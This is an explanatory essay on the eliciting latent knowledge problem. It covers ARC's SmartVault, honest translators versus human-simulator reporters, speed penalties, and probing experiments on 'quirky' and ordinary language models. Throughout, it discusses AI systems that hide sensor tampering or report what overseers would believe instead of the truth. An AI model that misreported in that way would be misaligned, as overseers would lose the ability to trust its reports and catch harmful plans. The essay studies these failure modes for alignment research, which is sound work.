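# When a neural network's knowledge has no single location: the cost of honest reporting

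## What a predictor knows and how a reporter answers for it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of training a machine learning model to answer honestly about facts that its internal computation reflects but its output does not show. The name and standard statement of the problem come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment.

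The problem's difficulty depends partly on where, if anywhere, a trained model stores the answer to a human question. The answer may be in one place, where a reader can look it up. It may be spread across many intermediate numbers, none of which means much by itself. Or the model may never have computed it, because it could predict correctly without it.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators (the machinery it can move) combine in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. An AI system runs the machinery, and the owner can watch the room through a camera.

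The core of that system is the predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs a video of what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome is good. Another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure uses it to pick, from many action sequences, one whose predicted video scores well.

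Only the predicted video gets a score. Some action sequence might swap the diamond for a fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the predicted video would still look fine. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system could find plans that fool all the sensors at once, and also because they want a training method that works in the worst case.

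But the predictor seems to contain the missing fact. If it can forecast exactly what a doctored camera will show, its computation must reflect the doctoring in some way. So the proposal is to attach a second model, the reporter, which takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the search drops that plan, and nobody needs to understand how the trick would have worked. The ELK report covers only plain questions like this one, which a person who understood what had happened could answer without doubt.

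### Bayes nets and posteriors

To argue about what a reporter might learn, we need some picture of how the predictor reasons. As a test case, the report assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph in which arrows run from each variable to the ones that depend on it directly. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and each variable has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its parents.

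A net with three variables and made-up numbers shows how it works. A theft happens with probability 0.10. If there is a theft, the thief tampers with the camera with probability 0.20, and without a theft nobody tampers. The picture shows a diamond if there was no theft or if the thief tampered. The three possible cases are no theft, theft without tampering, and theft with tampering.

| World | Probability | What the camera shows |
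|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.90 | Diamond |
| Theft, with tampering | 0.02 | Diamond |
| Theft, no tampering | 0.08 | Empty pedestal |

Suppose the camera shows a diamond. This rules out the last row, so an observer removes it and rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one. The probability of theft falls from 10 percent to 0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02), or about 2 percent. The probabilities of unobserved things, given the observations, are called the posterior, and computing them is called inference.

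Suppose the people overseeing the vault reason with this small net and the predictor has a better one. The plan under consideration repeatedly accesses one location in memory, which corrupts nearby locations and makes it possible to corrupt the camera. (Christiano and colleagues use this mechanism as an example of something people can notice without understanding what it does.) In the predictor's net, the choice of plan is a parent of both theft and tampering. Suppose that for this plan the tables put the probability of theft at 0.90 and the probability of tampering, given theft, at 1. The camera then shows a diamond whether or not there has been a theft, so the predictor's posterior for theft stays at 90 percent. The people see the same footage and actions, but their net puts the probability of theft at 2 percent.

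A search would turn up such a plan without anyone intending harm. The diamond appears on screen 92 times in 100 under the ordinary plan and every time under the tampering plan, so a search that scores plans by the picture on screen ranks the tampering plan higher.

Anyone can list the possible worlds for three variables, but 30 yes-or-no variables have more than a billion combinations, and a useful model of the world would need far more variables. It is still easy to run a net forwards by drawing a value for each variable at the top, then for its children, and so on down. Working backwards from an observation to its likely causes is hard, and a realistic system would have to approximate it.

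ARC's report models the predictor as a Bayes net, which is a simplification. ARC expects real predictors to be messier, with shortcuts, different models for different situations and perhaps algorithms that no one has thought of. It defends the simplification by arguing that a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one too, and that a messy predictor probably does some reasoning of this sort. That seems a fair argument for using the simplification to find flaws in a proposed training method, but it is weaker support for claims about what actual networks contain, which is an empirical matter.

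### Activations and probes

In practice the predictor would be a neural network, which turns its input into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own learned weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple function and sends the new list to the next layer. The numbers that the network computes between its input and its output are its activations. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the activations change with every input. General facts about how cameras fail could therefore be stored in the weights, but a sign that this camera fails under this plan has to appear in the activations for this plan.

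A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some fact from another network's activations. The simplest common version, a linear probe, gives each activation a weight, adds everything up and turns the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The list w picks out a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a set of activations lies along it. To train a probe for tampering, a researcher would collect videos already known to be tampered with or not, record the predictor's activations on each, and adjust w and b until p is high for the tampered videos and low for the rest.

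ARC's reporter is a less restricted version of the same idea. It can be a large network, it takes questions in ordinary language, and it shares all of the predictor's computation before the final step of producing a video.

### Two reporters that pass the same training

The reporter needs training examples, but people can't label the cases that matter most because they don't know what happened in them. The natural plan is to train on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, so the overseers can follow everything on the video and any tampering it attempts is obvious. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones correctly.

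The direct translator is one reporter that would do so. It starts from the predictor's posterior over the predictor's own variables. For each human concept in a question, it applies a function that computes the value of the corresponding human variable from some of the predictor's variables. It then answers from the human variables as a person would. When asked about theft under the memory-access plan, it outputs 90 percent.

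Christiano and colleagues concede that they cannot specify those translating functions precisely and have no general argument that they exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both somehow correspond to the same reality, so a translation should map the predictor's variables to reality, and then reality to the human's variables. For a question as concrete as whether a diamond is in a room, most people would recognise the right translation if they saw it.

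The human simulator reads the footage so far, the actions, and the predicted video, and ignores the rest of the predictor's internal state. It then infers what a human would infer from these, fills in the human's variables accordingly, and answers from those variables. Under the memory-access plan, it outputs 2 percent. It therefore reports what the overseers would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator reports what they should believe given everything the predictor has inferred.

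The honest reporter and the simulator never disagree on the training questions. The overseers chose cases that a person watching the video gets right, so what people would believe matches what they should believe. Both reporters therefore have the same training error, and the answers alone don't push gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its error, towards either one. If anything, the labels favour the simulator, because humans produced them by watching videos, which is the process it copies. When a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator repeats it and scores better than the honest reporter. The ELK report mostly sets labelling mistakes aside because the problem remains even with perfect labels.

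The direct translator and the simulator give different answers when tampering leaves no sign that a human would catch. The direct translator's answer changes because the predictor's posterior still reflects the theft, while the simulator's answer stays the same because the predicted video looks normal.

One might try to close this gap with harder training questions. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong, so the harder question exposes its flaw. But a more thorough simulator would check for all hundred weaknesses and answer correctly.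 It would still fail on an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach the overseers more physics, but the same argument would apply to the better-informed overseers. It requires only that gradient descent can give a predictor some kinds of understanding more efficiently than any process of explanation can give them to people. If so, then for a given amount of computation, the predictor will use some facts that the best-informed humans lack, and a simulator of those humans will pass every test they can set. Christiano and colleagues call this advantage plausible but unproven. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announces a contest offering $5,000 to $50,000 for new training strategies, the Alignment Research Center also tells entrants to allow for the possibility that some undetectable tampering has no similarity, in human terms, to the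 detectable kind, in which case practice on crude tricks would not help with subtle ones.

If we can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, we might be able to by how they compute them. One suggestion is a speed penalty, a term in training that penalizes the reporter for the computation it uses, so that training favors the faster of two reporters with identical answers. Whether the faster one is honest depends on how much computation it takes to get an answer out of the predictor.

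### Localized, spread and uncomputed answers

A localized answer is held in one variable of the predictor, or in one direction of its activations. The ELK report mentions the simplest instance, a single neuron (one of the network's computing units) whose value tracks whether there is a diamond in the room. The direct translator then only has to read one number, which a linear probe could also do. It is still possible to pick the wrong number, since a network that models people might also have a neuron that tracks whether a human thinks the diamond is there.

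When an answer is spread out, many internal variables together determine it, and no single variable holds it. In the report's illustration, the predictor has a variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position, but no variable for the diamond's location. The human's net has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". To translate, the reporter loops over the positions, finds the one that contains the diamond and checks which of the human's options covers it.

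A grid of 100 by 100 by 100 has a million entries. Suppose the predictor is certain about every entry and stores each as a code for a material, perhaps 3 for air and 7 for diamond. Each entry is easy to read, but finding a code for air rules out only one position and leaves 999,999. If the diamond is on the grid, the reporter can stop scanning when it finds it, which happens halfway through on average if the diamond is equally likely to be anywhere. If the diamond is gone, the reporter has to scan every entry before it can say so. Doubling the resolution along each side raises the count to eight million entries, although the human's question is still whether the diamond is there. The Alignment Research Center asked contestants to handle an extreme version of this problem, in which the predictor's net is arbitrarily large and a single human variable depends on a constant fraction of it.

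Whether an answer counts as spread or localized depends on how the predictor stores the information. Suppose that instead of material codes it kept a separate number for each position, 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise. The sum of those numbers over the positions inside the vault would be 1 if the vault holds the diamond and 0 if it doesn't. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so by the definition above the answer would count as localized in a direction of the activations, even though the sum includes a number for every position in the vault. With material codes no such shortcut exists, and the reader has to test the entries one by one.

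An uncomputed answer is one that follows from information the predictor holds but that the predictor never computes. For example, a thief might switch the camera feed to an old recording and then head for one of two exits with the diamond. The predictor's activations contain the thief's route and the times at which guards pass each exit, which together determine whether the diamond leaves the building. But once the recording is playing, the video no longer depends on what happens at the exits. Computing the thief's fate would not make the predicted video more accurate, so training does not reward it. The contest rules also allow for a more extreme case, in which the camera and actuators have lost all connection to the world and a convincing simulation has replaced them, so that no later action would reveal that anything was wrong.

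The missing step may be small, as it is with the thief and the guards, or it may be impossible in practice. A predictor that has seen an encrypted message may have enough information to determine the original text in principle, but no feasible amount of computing will recover it.

There is no sharp border between spread and uncomputed answers. The position grid contains all the relevant facts, which only need collecting, whereas with the thief someone has to reason forward to a fact that isn't listed. But the predictor with the grid never computed "the diamond is in the vault" either, since it never did the required scan over a million entries. We can imagine a series of cases that shade from collecting into reasoning, with no obvious place to draw the line.

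Some people think honest answers take little computation, because the predictor has already done the difficult inference and a direct translator can reuse the result. Others think honesty can take more computation than imitating human beliefs, because translation may have to use a large part of an enormous predictor, while the human's model of the world stays the same size. A third view is that the predictor doesn't know an answer it never computed, so a reporter that fails to give that answer isn't withholding anything.

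## The view that honest answers are cheap because the predictor has done the work

On the optimistic view of ELK, an honest reporter can reuse the predictor's most demanding computation, while a human simulator has to start again from the video.

### Reusing the predictor's inference

Christiano and colleagues make this argument when they discuss the speed penalty. With such a penalty, training tries to minimize a sum:

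total loss = error on the training questions + λ × computation the reporter uses

Here λ sets how heavily computation counts. The direct translator and the human simulator have the same training error, so the choice between them depends on the second term.

The simulator needs a lot of computation because human beliefs depend on one another. Whether a person thinks the diamond is there depends on whether they trust the camera, which depends on things like whether the picture flickered or a guard looked alarmed. So answering even one question requires inference over the human's whole Bayes net. The direct translator avoids this because it only has to "look up" the predictor's relevant results and convert them into an answer.

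The computation saved by translating rather than simulating might grow along with the AI, which the optimistic view needs if honest answers are to keep taking less computation in very capable systems. Translation may be slow when the predictor is huge. The ELK report describes a hypothetical predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question might mean looking at a great many of them. If the simulator used a fixed amount of computation, a large enough predictor would always make translation the slower option. But a simulator that tries its best can keep spending computation on better approximations, and a larger predictor has done more inference for the translator to reuse.

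This argument depends on the training questions. If a quick approximation in the human's net already answers all of them correctly, the simulator can use it without further inference. Very hard problems don't help either, because both reporters could fail on something like an encrypted message, leaving the translator with no advantage. The argument needs questions between these extremes, where the predictor has solved a hard inference problem, the trainers know the answer, and a simulator could get it only by repeating the inference. These may be rare, because the trainers pick cases that people can follow on the video. Christiano and colleagues still think this objection leaves "much more hope" than the ones they raise against earlier proposals, and they don't rule out a clever dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage.

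The report also discusses a version of the argument based on the reporter's size instead of its speed. A simulator has to contain the entire human model, while a translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, and a reporter built for a single question would need only a few definitions. This version seems weaker to me than the one about speed, if only because a long definition doesn't save any inference to make up for its length. The definitions get longer the further the predictor's concepts are from ours, and according to the report, there is no obvious upper limit.

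### Christiano's bound on the reporter

Reusing the predictor's inference wouldn't make honest answers easy to compute if translation could be arbitrarily complex. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, made this point in an exchange with Christiano, arguing that ELK is intractable if the worst case allows arbitrarily complex translations.

Christiano replied that a translator can grow without limit as the predictor grows and still stay small relative to it. If the translator always needs 0.1 percent of the predictor's computation, for example, training the two together might not be much harder than training the predictor alone.

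Why should the ratio stay low? Christiano's answer relies on a definition of knowledge. He wants to count the predictor as knowing the value of X only when it behaves differently depending on X, and does so in order to get a lower loss (the measure of error that training reduces). On that definition, he sees some hope for a bound of this form:

complexity of the reporter ≤ complexity of the part of the predictor that does the work + a term that depends only on the human's model

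A decent argument supports the first term. If the predictor's behavior depends on X, some part of its computation must differ depending on whether X is true. At worst, a reporter could repeat that part, so it would not need any information about the world that the predictor hadn't already computed.

The second term rests on the hopeful assumption that once the reporter has the relevant computation, the work of turning it into a human answer doesn't depend on how the predictor is organized. But suppose a theft affects the predicted video through a thousand small traces, such as shadows, reflections and the way a guard walks, and the predictor never combines them. The reporter can read each trace once and stay well within the bound, but combining them into a judgment about whether a theft occurred might itself be a hard inference problem. The definition doesn't exclude that possibility.

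Christiano concedes that the definition is informal, and calls this the main way ELK is not well defined. He prefers to work on cases where the predictor obviously knows the answer and leave the borderline ones for later. The definition also makes the bound easier to meet, because it leaves out facts that no longer affect the predictions, such as what happened to a thief hidden by a doctored camera feed.

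Even if the bound holds, honest answers may not take less computation than simulated ones. A translator that used 0.1 percent of a predictor with 10¹³ variables would still use ten billion of them, while the human's net stayed the same size. People who think honest answers can take more computation than simulated ones start from this comparison.

### Language models with a quirk

The optimistic view would be better supported if real networks held answers in a form that takes little computation to read. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) test this most directly in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*. They set out to make networks that can answer a question correctly but sometimes give a wrong answer anyway.

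They wrote 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers and fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each dataset, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name was Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one higher than it should be. Another dataset asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second one, and Bob answers according to whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never".

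The researchers then trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. The two differ only on Bob's prompts. This resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, with the model's own output in place of human belief.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. To see how much of the truth a probe had recovered, they compared it with a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels in Bob's prompts, and a ceiling, from a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's:

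share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method gave the network each question twice, once with each answer attached, and fed both sets of activations to a linear probe. When trained on Alice's prompts and applied to Bob's, the probe recovered 89 percent of the gap. A harder test trained the probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor in that test was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap.

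Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth whichever name was in the prompt, but in later layers they sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe's performance on data like its training data was close to the best at any layer. This rule doesn't require any of Bob's answers.

The datasets behind the average differ in whether Bob's answer depends on the true one. On hard additions the best probe recovered 81 percent, but Bob's rule for addition refers to the true sum, so computing that sum first would help a network follow the rule. The negation dataset is a better test because the name comes at the start of the prompt and Bob's answer needs only a check for a few words, so the network could have produced it without working out the true answer. The probe still recovered 86 percent, which suggests that the network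 computed the true answer anyway.

That supports the optimistic view, though the training method may have contributed to the result. The researchers mostly used a light form of fine-tuning that changes the weights very little, so the older computation may have survived. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, average recovery by the best method on the tougher test fell from 76 to 69 percent (they left the largest model out of this comparison). I suspect longer training could remove more of the unneeded computation, but the experiment doesn't settle that.

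Mallen and colleagues also tried probes that need no labels. One of these looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Such a probe could in principle train on questions that people can't answer. It recovered 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on everything. Recovery rose with the capability of the underlying model, which is a more hopeful result for ELK.

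### Answers a model can recognize but does not give

The quirky models gave wrong answers because researchers had trained them to. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for the same kind of gap in ordinary language models, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, record labels and book authors.

They define a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it would produce the answer, or from a linear probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than any score based on the output.

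One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Two of the six candidate answers were acceptable and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of an acceptable answer and a wrong one. Scoring answers by the model's probability of producing them ranked the acceptable answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

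Across three models and four kinds of question, the probe beat the best output-based score every time, by 40 percent on average. The gap depended heavily on the model, at 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. For about 7 percent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that a model's output can understate what a probe that needs little compute can get from its activations. It is weaker evidence that the probe is just looking up an answer the network had already computed. Gekhman and colleagues gave the network a question together with a candidate answer, and the probe read the resulting activations, so the network could do new computation on each candidate. It may recognize "Volvo Buses" as correct without having computed that answer from the question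 alone. ARC's reporter has to work from a predictor that has processed footage and actions but has not been given the question of whether the diamond is in the vault.

### How far truth probes carry over

A reporter is useful only if what it reads means the same thing on unfamiliar questions. Much of the work on this concerns truth directions, which are directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. If every model had one such direction and it worked for all subjects, honest reporting would take very little computation beyond the predictor's own.

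*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that some language models have no consistent truth direction, and that having one is closely related to how capable the model is. When a model has one, a simple probe trained on labelled examples is enough to find it. But *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that superficial changes to how a statement is presented worsen the separation between true and false, across several kinds of probe, model and dataset. This would be a serious weakness in a vault, where the dangerous plans are likely to produce unusual inputs.

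The subject matters as well as the presentation. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that general truth directions exist alongside ones that work only in a particular domain, which would explain why earlier studies found both broad success and dramatic failure. When they intervened on the activations to change a model's behavior, the domain-specific directions worked better. One explanation they offer is that a general direction is a blend that a probe can detect, while only the narrower directions affect the output. They also found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, separates sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) further from other kinds of truth and falsehood. This is unwelcome for ELK because agreeing with a mistaken user is fairly close to what a human simulator does.

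The failures most relevant to reuse come from questions that take several steps. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a linear probe at every layer of four models. The tasks ranged from judging statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" to counting the German cities in a list and checking sums with up to three operations.

Probes were nearly perfect on simple facts from an early layer, but in layers 4 to 10 of the main model, a probe trained on plain statements got their negated versions almost exactly backwards, apparently because it had picked up a feature tied to how the sentence was phrased. This problem was gone by the middle layers. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic even worked on simple facts about cities, with an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25.

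Counting was much harder. A probe trained on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country reached 0.82 on that task. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can compare two facts instead of counting, reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. The drop began with lists of three. Similarly, a probe trained on two-step sums stayed below 0.65 on three-step sums.

These numbers are limited evidence. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last position in each statement, and they acknowledge that the network might hold the answer in a distributed or nonlinear form. They also didn't check whether the models could do the tasks. If a model with 8 billion parameters can't check a three-step sum without writing anything down, there was no answer for the probe to find. Still, the 0.82 shows that some information about five-city counts was linearly readable, and the probe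 trained on two cities mostly failed to pick it up. A reporter trained on easy cases could fail in the same way.

### Why the questions may be too easy

All these experiments require questions with known answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that they couldn't practically test questions that human experts struggle with, because they would have had no known answers to check the probes against. The hard questions in their datasets are hard only relative to the others.

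Testing on language models may bias the results toward the optimistic view. These models learn from human text, much of which depends on facts such as which country Paris is in. Having such a fact available in one place improves many different predictions, so training favors that arrangement. The answers tested are also names or choices between two options, which a single direction can represent. A model that predicts camera footage might benefit much less from having one variable for "the diamond is still in the vault", and could leave that answer spread across the network or not compute it at all.

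The models that Mallen, Gekhman and Poulis studied were also small, with at most about 12 billion parameters. Two of the findings above suggest that more capable models are easier to probe, but the researchers measured this on questions that people can answer. More capable models may also hold more answers that nobody can check, and no one has shown that those answers become easier to read.

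## The view that honest answers can cost more than imitating human beliefs

On the pessimistic view, a speed penalty stops favoring the honest reporter once the predictor is large enough, because translating the predictor's knowledge takes more computation as the predictor grows, while the computation needed to simulate the human depends only on the human's model.

### The counterexample to the speed penalty

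Christiano and colleagues need two assumptions to turn this into a counterexample. The first, from the contest rules, is that a single human variable depends on a fixed fraction of the predictor's variables, so the translator's work grows in proportion to the predictor's size. The second is that the simulator can do good enough inference in the human's Bayes net with a fixed amount of work.

The second assumption is less certain than the first because it holds only if the training questions are easy enough. The Alignment Research Center asks contest entrants to assume that the simulator answers as well as the translator, and that a human questioner can't think of questions that would force the simulator to do hard inference. But the rules allow that someone designing the training algorithm might find a way to generate such questions, which is why Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful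 about this counterexample than about their others.

The simulator's work may not stay fixed either. ARC defines the human's net as everything people understand after AI assistants have run experiments and weighed arguments for them, within a limit on computation. A developer who uses more computation for the predictor can presumably use more for the assistants too, which would leave a larger human net to simulate. The assistants might use far more computation on one training question than the predictor uses on one prediction, since a modest number of carefully labeled questions could be enough. The counterexample still holds if the human's net grows more slowly than the predictor's. The contest rules stipulate that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. Whether it would be large in practice depends on how much the assistants can teach people, which the argument does not establish.

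### Affordable, but not what training selects

Discussions of ELK involve two comparisons of resources that are easy to confuse. The first compares what the translator needs with what the predictor needs, to judge whether honest reporting is practical. The ELK report's formal problem statement requires the finished system to run in about the same time as the original and to take a similar amount of computation to train. The second compares what the translator needs with what the simulator needs, to judge which of them training will select. Christiano's hoped-for bound, which keeps the reporter small relative to the predictor, only addresses whether honest reporting is practical.

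To illustrate how far apart the two answers can be, suppose, with invented numbers, that the translator always uses 0.1 percent as many operations as the predictor and the simulator always uses 10⁹ operations.

| Predictor's operations | Translator's operations | Simulator's operations | Faster reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | Translator |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | Neither |
| 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ | Simulator |
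| 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | Simulator |

If the predictor uses 10¹³ operations, adding the translator's 10¹⁰ increases the total by only 0.1%, which a developer would hardly notice. But the speed penalty depends only on the reporter's operations, so it is ten times as large for the translator as for the simulator, which uses 10⁹. Training therefore still selects the simulator.

The two reporters need the same amount of computation when 0.001 × P = 10⁹, which means a predictor of P = 10¹² operations. The speed penalty favors the honest reporter for smaller predictors and the simulator for larger ones. Researchers could therefore test this safety method on predictors of 10¹¹ operations, find that it works every time, and then apply it to a predictor a hundred times larger, where it selects the simulator.

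Changing the strength of the penalty doesn't help. With equal error on the training questions, the two total losses differ by λ × (10¹⁰ − 10⁹), so the simulator comes out ahead for every positive λ. Suppose the trainers find some questions that only the translator gets right, one in every thousand, and that the error term is simply the share of wrong answers. The translator then has a lower total loss only if

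λ × 9 × 10⁹ < 0.001

which means λ has to be below about 10⁻¹³. The good questions are doing the work in this case, and the speed penalty gets in their way. Nor would it help to make λ negative and reward slowness, because a simulator can always run useless calculations to pass the time.

The point at which honest answers start to take more computation than imitating human beliefs depends on how much of the predictor the translator has to read. In a messy predictor, most of the parameters may describe something other than one big model of the world. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works on a pure Bayes net of up to 10⁹ parameters might keep working on a messy AI of up to 10¹². In the invented example, the same factor of a thousand would move the crossover from 10¹² operations to 10¹⁵, which delays it but doesn't prevent it.

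### Hard questions and mixed reporters

The simulator's fixed cost is the part of the example that a clever dataset could change. Keep the predictor at 10¹³ operations, and suppose that on a share f of the training questions the simulator can find the answer only by repeating the predictor's inference, at a cost of 10¹³. Its average cost per question becomes

(1 − f) × 10⁹ + f × 10¹³

This passes the translator's 10¹⁰ when f reaches about 0.0009, or one question in 1,100. So a small share of hard questions would make pure simulation the slower option, provided the trainers could find hard questions that people can label.

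Training could also produce a mixed reporter, which tries simulation first and translates only when it gets stuck. If one question in a thousand is hard, it would use about 1.01 × 10⁹ operations on average (ignoring those needed to notice that it is stuck), roughly a tenth of what the pure translator uses. But it would fail in the cases that matter. When someone has doctored the camera, a person watching the video doesn't find the question hard. The footage looks normal, so simulation quickly produces the answer that the diamond is safe, and the mixed reporter gives that answer without translating.

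Christiano and colleagues accept that answering honestly may take more computation than imitating human beliefs. For a preference for speed to favor honesty, they say, translation would have to save enough time to be worthwhile, and no other change to the simulator could save more. They think honesty is unlikely to be exactly the fastest policy, but they would settle for a fastest reporter that contains a direct translator somewhere inside it, as the mixed reporter does. The hardest part of the problem might then be over, they think, because a further training method could try to separate the translator from the rest.

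*Musings on the Speed Prior*, an essay written in reply to the ELK report, is more skeptical about this route. (A speed prior is a preference for faster models, which is what a speed penalty amounts to.) The essay grants that the translator might be faster than the simulator, but points out that it also has to beat every other way of producing the answers. If trainers push the preference for speed far enough, they get a lookup table that has memorized the training answers and is useless for anything else. To avoid this, they have to add a preference for models with short descriptions. But a translator may take far longer to describe than a simulator, and the extra length can outweigh the time it saves.

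The essay illustrates the risk with spheres bouncing around in a box. Suppose most spheres collide only with their neighbors during training. A preference for short descriptions leads to one general rule for collisions between any two spheres. A preference for speed leads to a program that checks only nearby pairs, which is faster and just as accurate until the spheres start to mix. A translator could go wrong in the same way, by checking only the places where diamonds turned up in training. The author notes that a more varied training set would force the program to check more pairs, but still doubts that a preference for speed can solve the problem by itself, without dismissing the idea.

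### How to count computation

All the figures above count operations. A designer could instead penalize depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. To find out whether any of 10¹⁰ entries contains the diamond, a reporter needs about 10¹⁰ checks, but it can run them in parallel and then combine the results in pairs over 34 rounds. Doubling the number of entries adds one round. The growth that ARC's counterexample relies on therefore almost disappears when measured by depth, at least for translations that only collect facts. A translation that has to reason forward through a sequence of events, each depending on the last, would gain much less.

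A depth penalty may not select the honest reporter, because the simulator can also do work in parallel, such as testing many possible explanations of the footage at once, and a lookup table is very shallow. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the claim that a reporter will always do better to reuse the predictor's net, and replies that this depends on details such as whether the penalty applies to depth. Even then, the outcome depends on the length of each reporter's description, and the simulator could win without careful adjustment.

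A third option is to penalize the total number of components in the reporter's circuit. This penalizes size and computation together, so there is no balance between them to tune. *Musings on the Speed Prior* treats this version as the most promising, though its author knows of no particular reason why it would strike the right balance for ELK and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

### Cells and objects in the Game of Life

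People can always argue about what an honest translation would involve in the example of diamonds and vaults, so Christiano and colleagues work through one case in which both reporters have a definite procedure. The case uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead.

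The predictor in this example has learned the true rules. Its internal state is a posterior over complete histories of the grid, which rules out every history that doesn't match the observations.

The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, never the cells themselves. They have learned to recognize a handful of objects from how these totals change. Type D, which players of the game call a glider, adds 5 to the count and moves diagonally. Type A adds 4 and stays still. When two objects collide, they turn into an "active" object, a catch-all for patterns that people can't follow. At each step, an active object has a 10 percent chance of becoming stable and a 2 percent chance of emitting a D, among other possibilities. People consider possible histories of objects and discard those that don't fit their observations, just as the predictor does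 with histories of cells.

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a D is at a certain location at a certain time. The direct translator converts "D" into the pattern of cells that makes up a D. It then goes through every cell history in the predictor's posterior and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern appears at that location and time.

The human simulator goes through the same cell histories, but for each one it works out the totals the sensors would show and runs human inference on them to get a probability for each object history. It then adds up the probabilities of the object histories that have a D in the right place, weighting each by the probability of the cell history it came from.

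Christiano and colleagues assume that most of these steps take little computation, so they compare only the translator's check of the pattern with the simulator's check of whether object histories fit the observations. The pattern check takes time proportional to the number of cells in the pattern. They assume the time for the simulator's check grows more slowly, because people who deal with larger objects would have correspondingly coarser observations. So if the objects are large enough, the honest answer may take more computation. They make a parallel argument about program length, since the translator has to store a pattern cell by cell, while a description of how objects behave grows more slowly.

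The result depends heavily on the assumption that observations get coarser as objects grow. Suppose the pattern for some object grows from 10⁸ cells to 10¹⁰. If the sensors still report blocks of a million cells, the object covers 10,000 blocks instead of 100, and people have a hundred times as many totals to explain. The simulator might still be faster, since it handles one number where the translator handles a million cells, but its advantage would no longer grow with the objects. If the blocks grow with the objects, people always have about 100 totals per object, and the translator becomes slower and slower by comparison. The second case seems closer to the truth for ordinary objects. A one-carat diamond contains around 10²² atoms, but that number doesn't affect how hard it is to recognize a diamond on camera.

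The loops in the pseudocode deserve a closer look too. Let N be the number of cell histories in the predictor's posterior and n the number of cells in the pattern. Let x be the work of finding out what the sensors would show in one cell history, M the number of object histories that people consider, and h the work of checking one of those against the observations. As written, the two procedures cost roughly

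translator: N × n

simulator: N × (x + M × h)

Both reporters, the simulator and the translator, loop over all N cell histories, so a predictor that considers more possible worlds slows them down equally. This differs from the general argument, in which the simulator's work depends only on the human's model.

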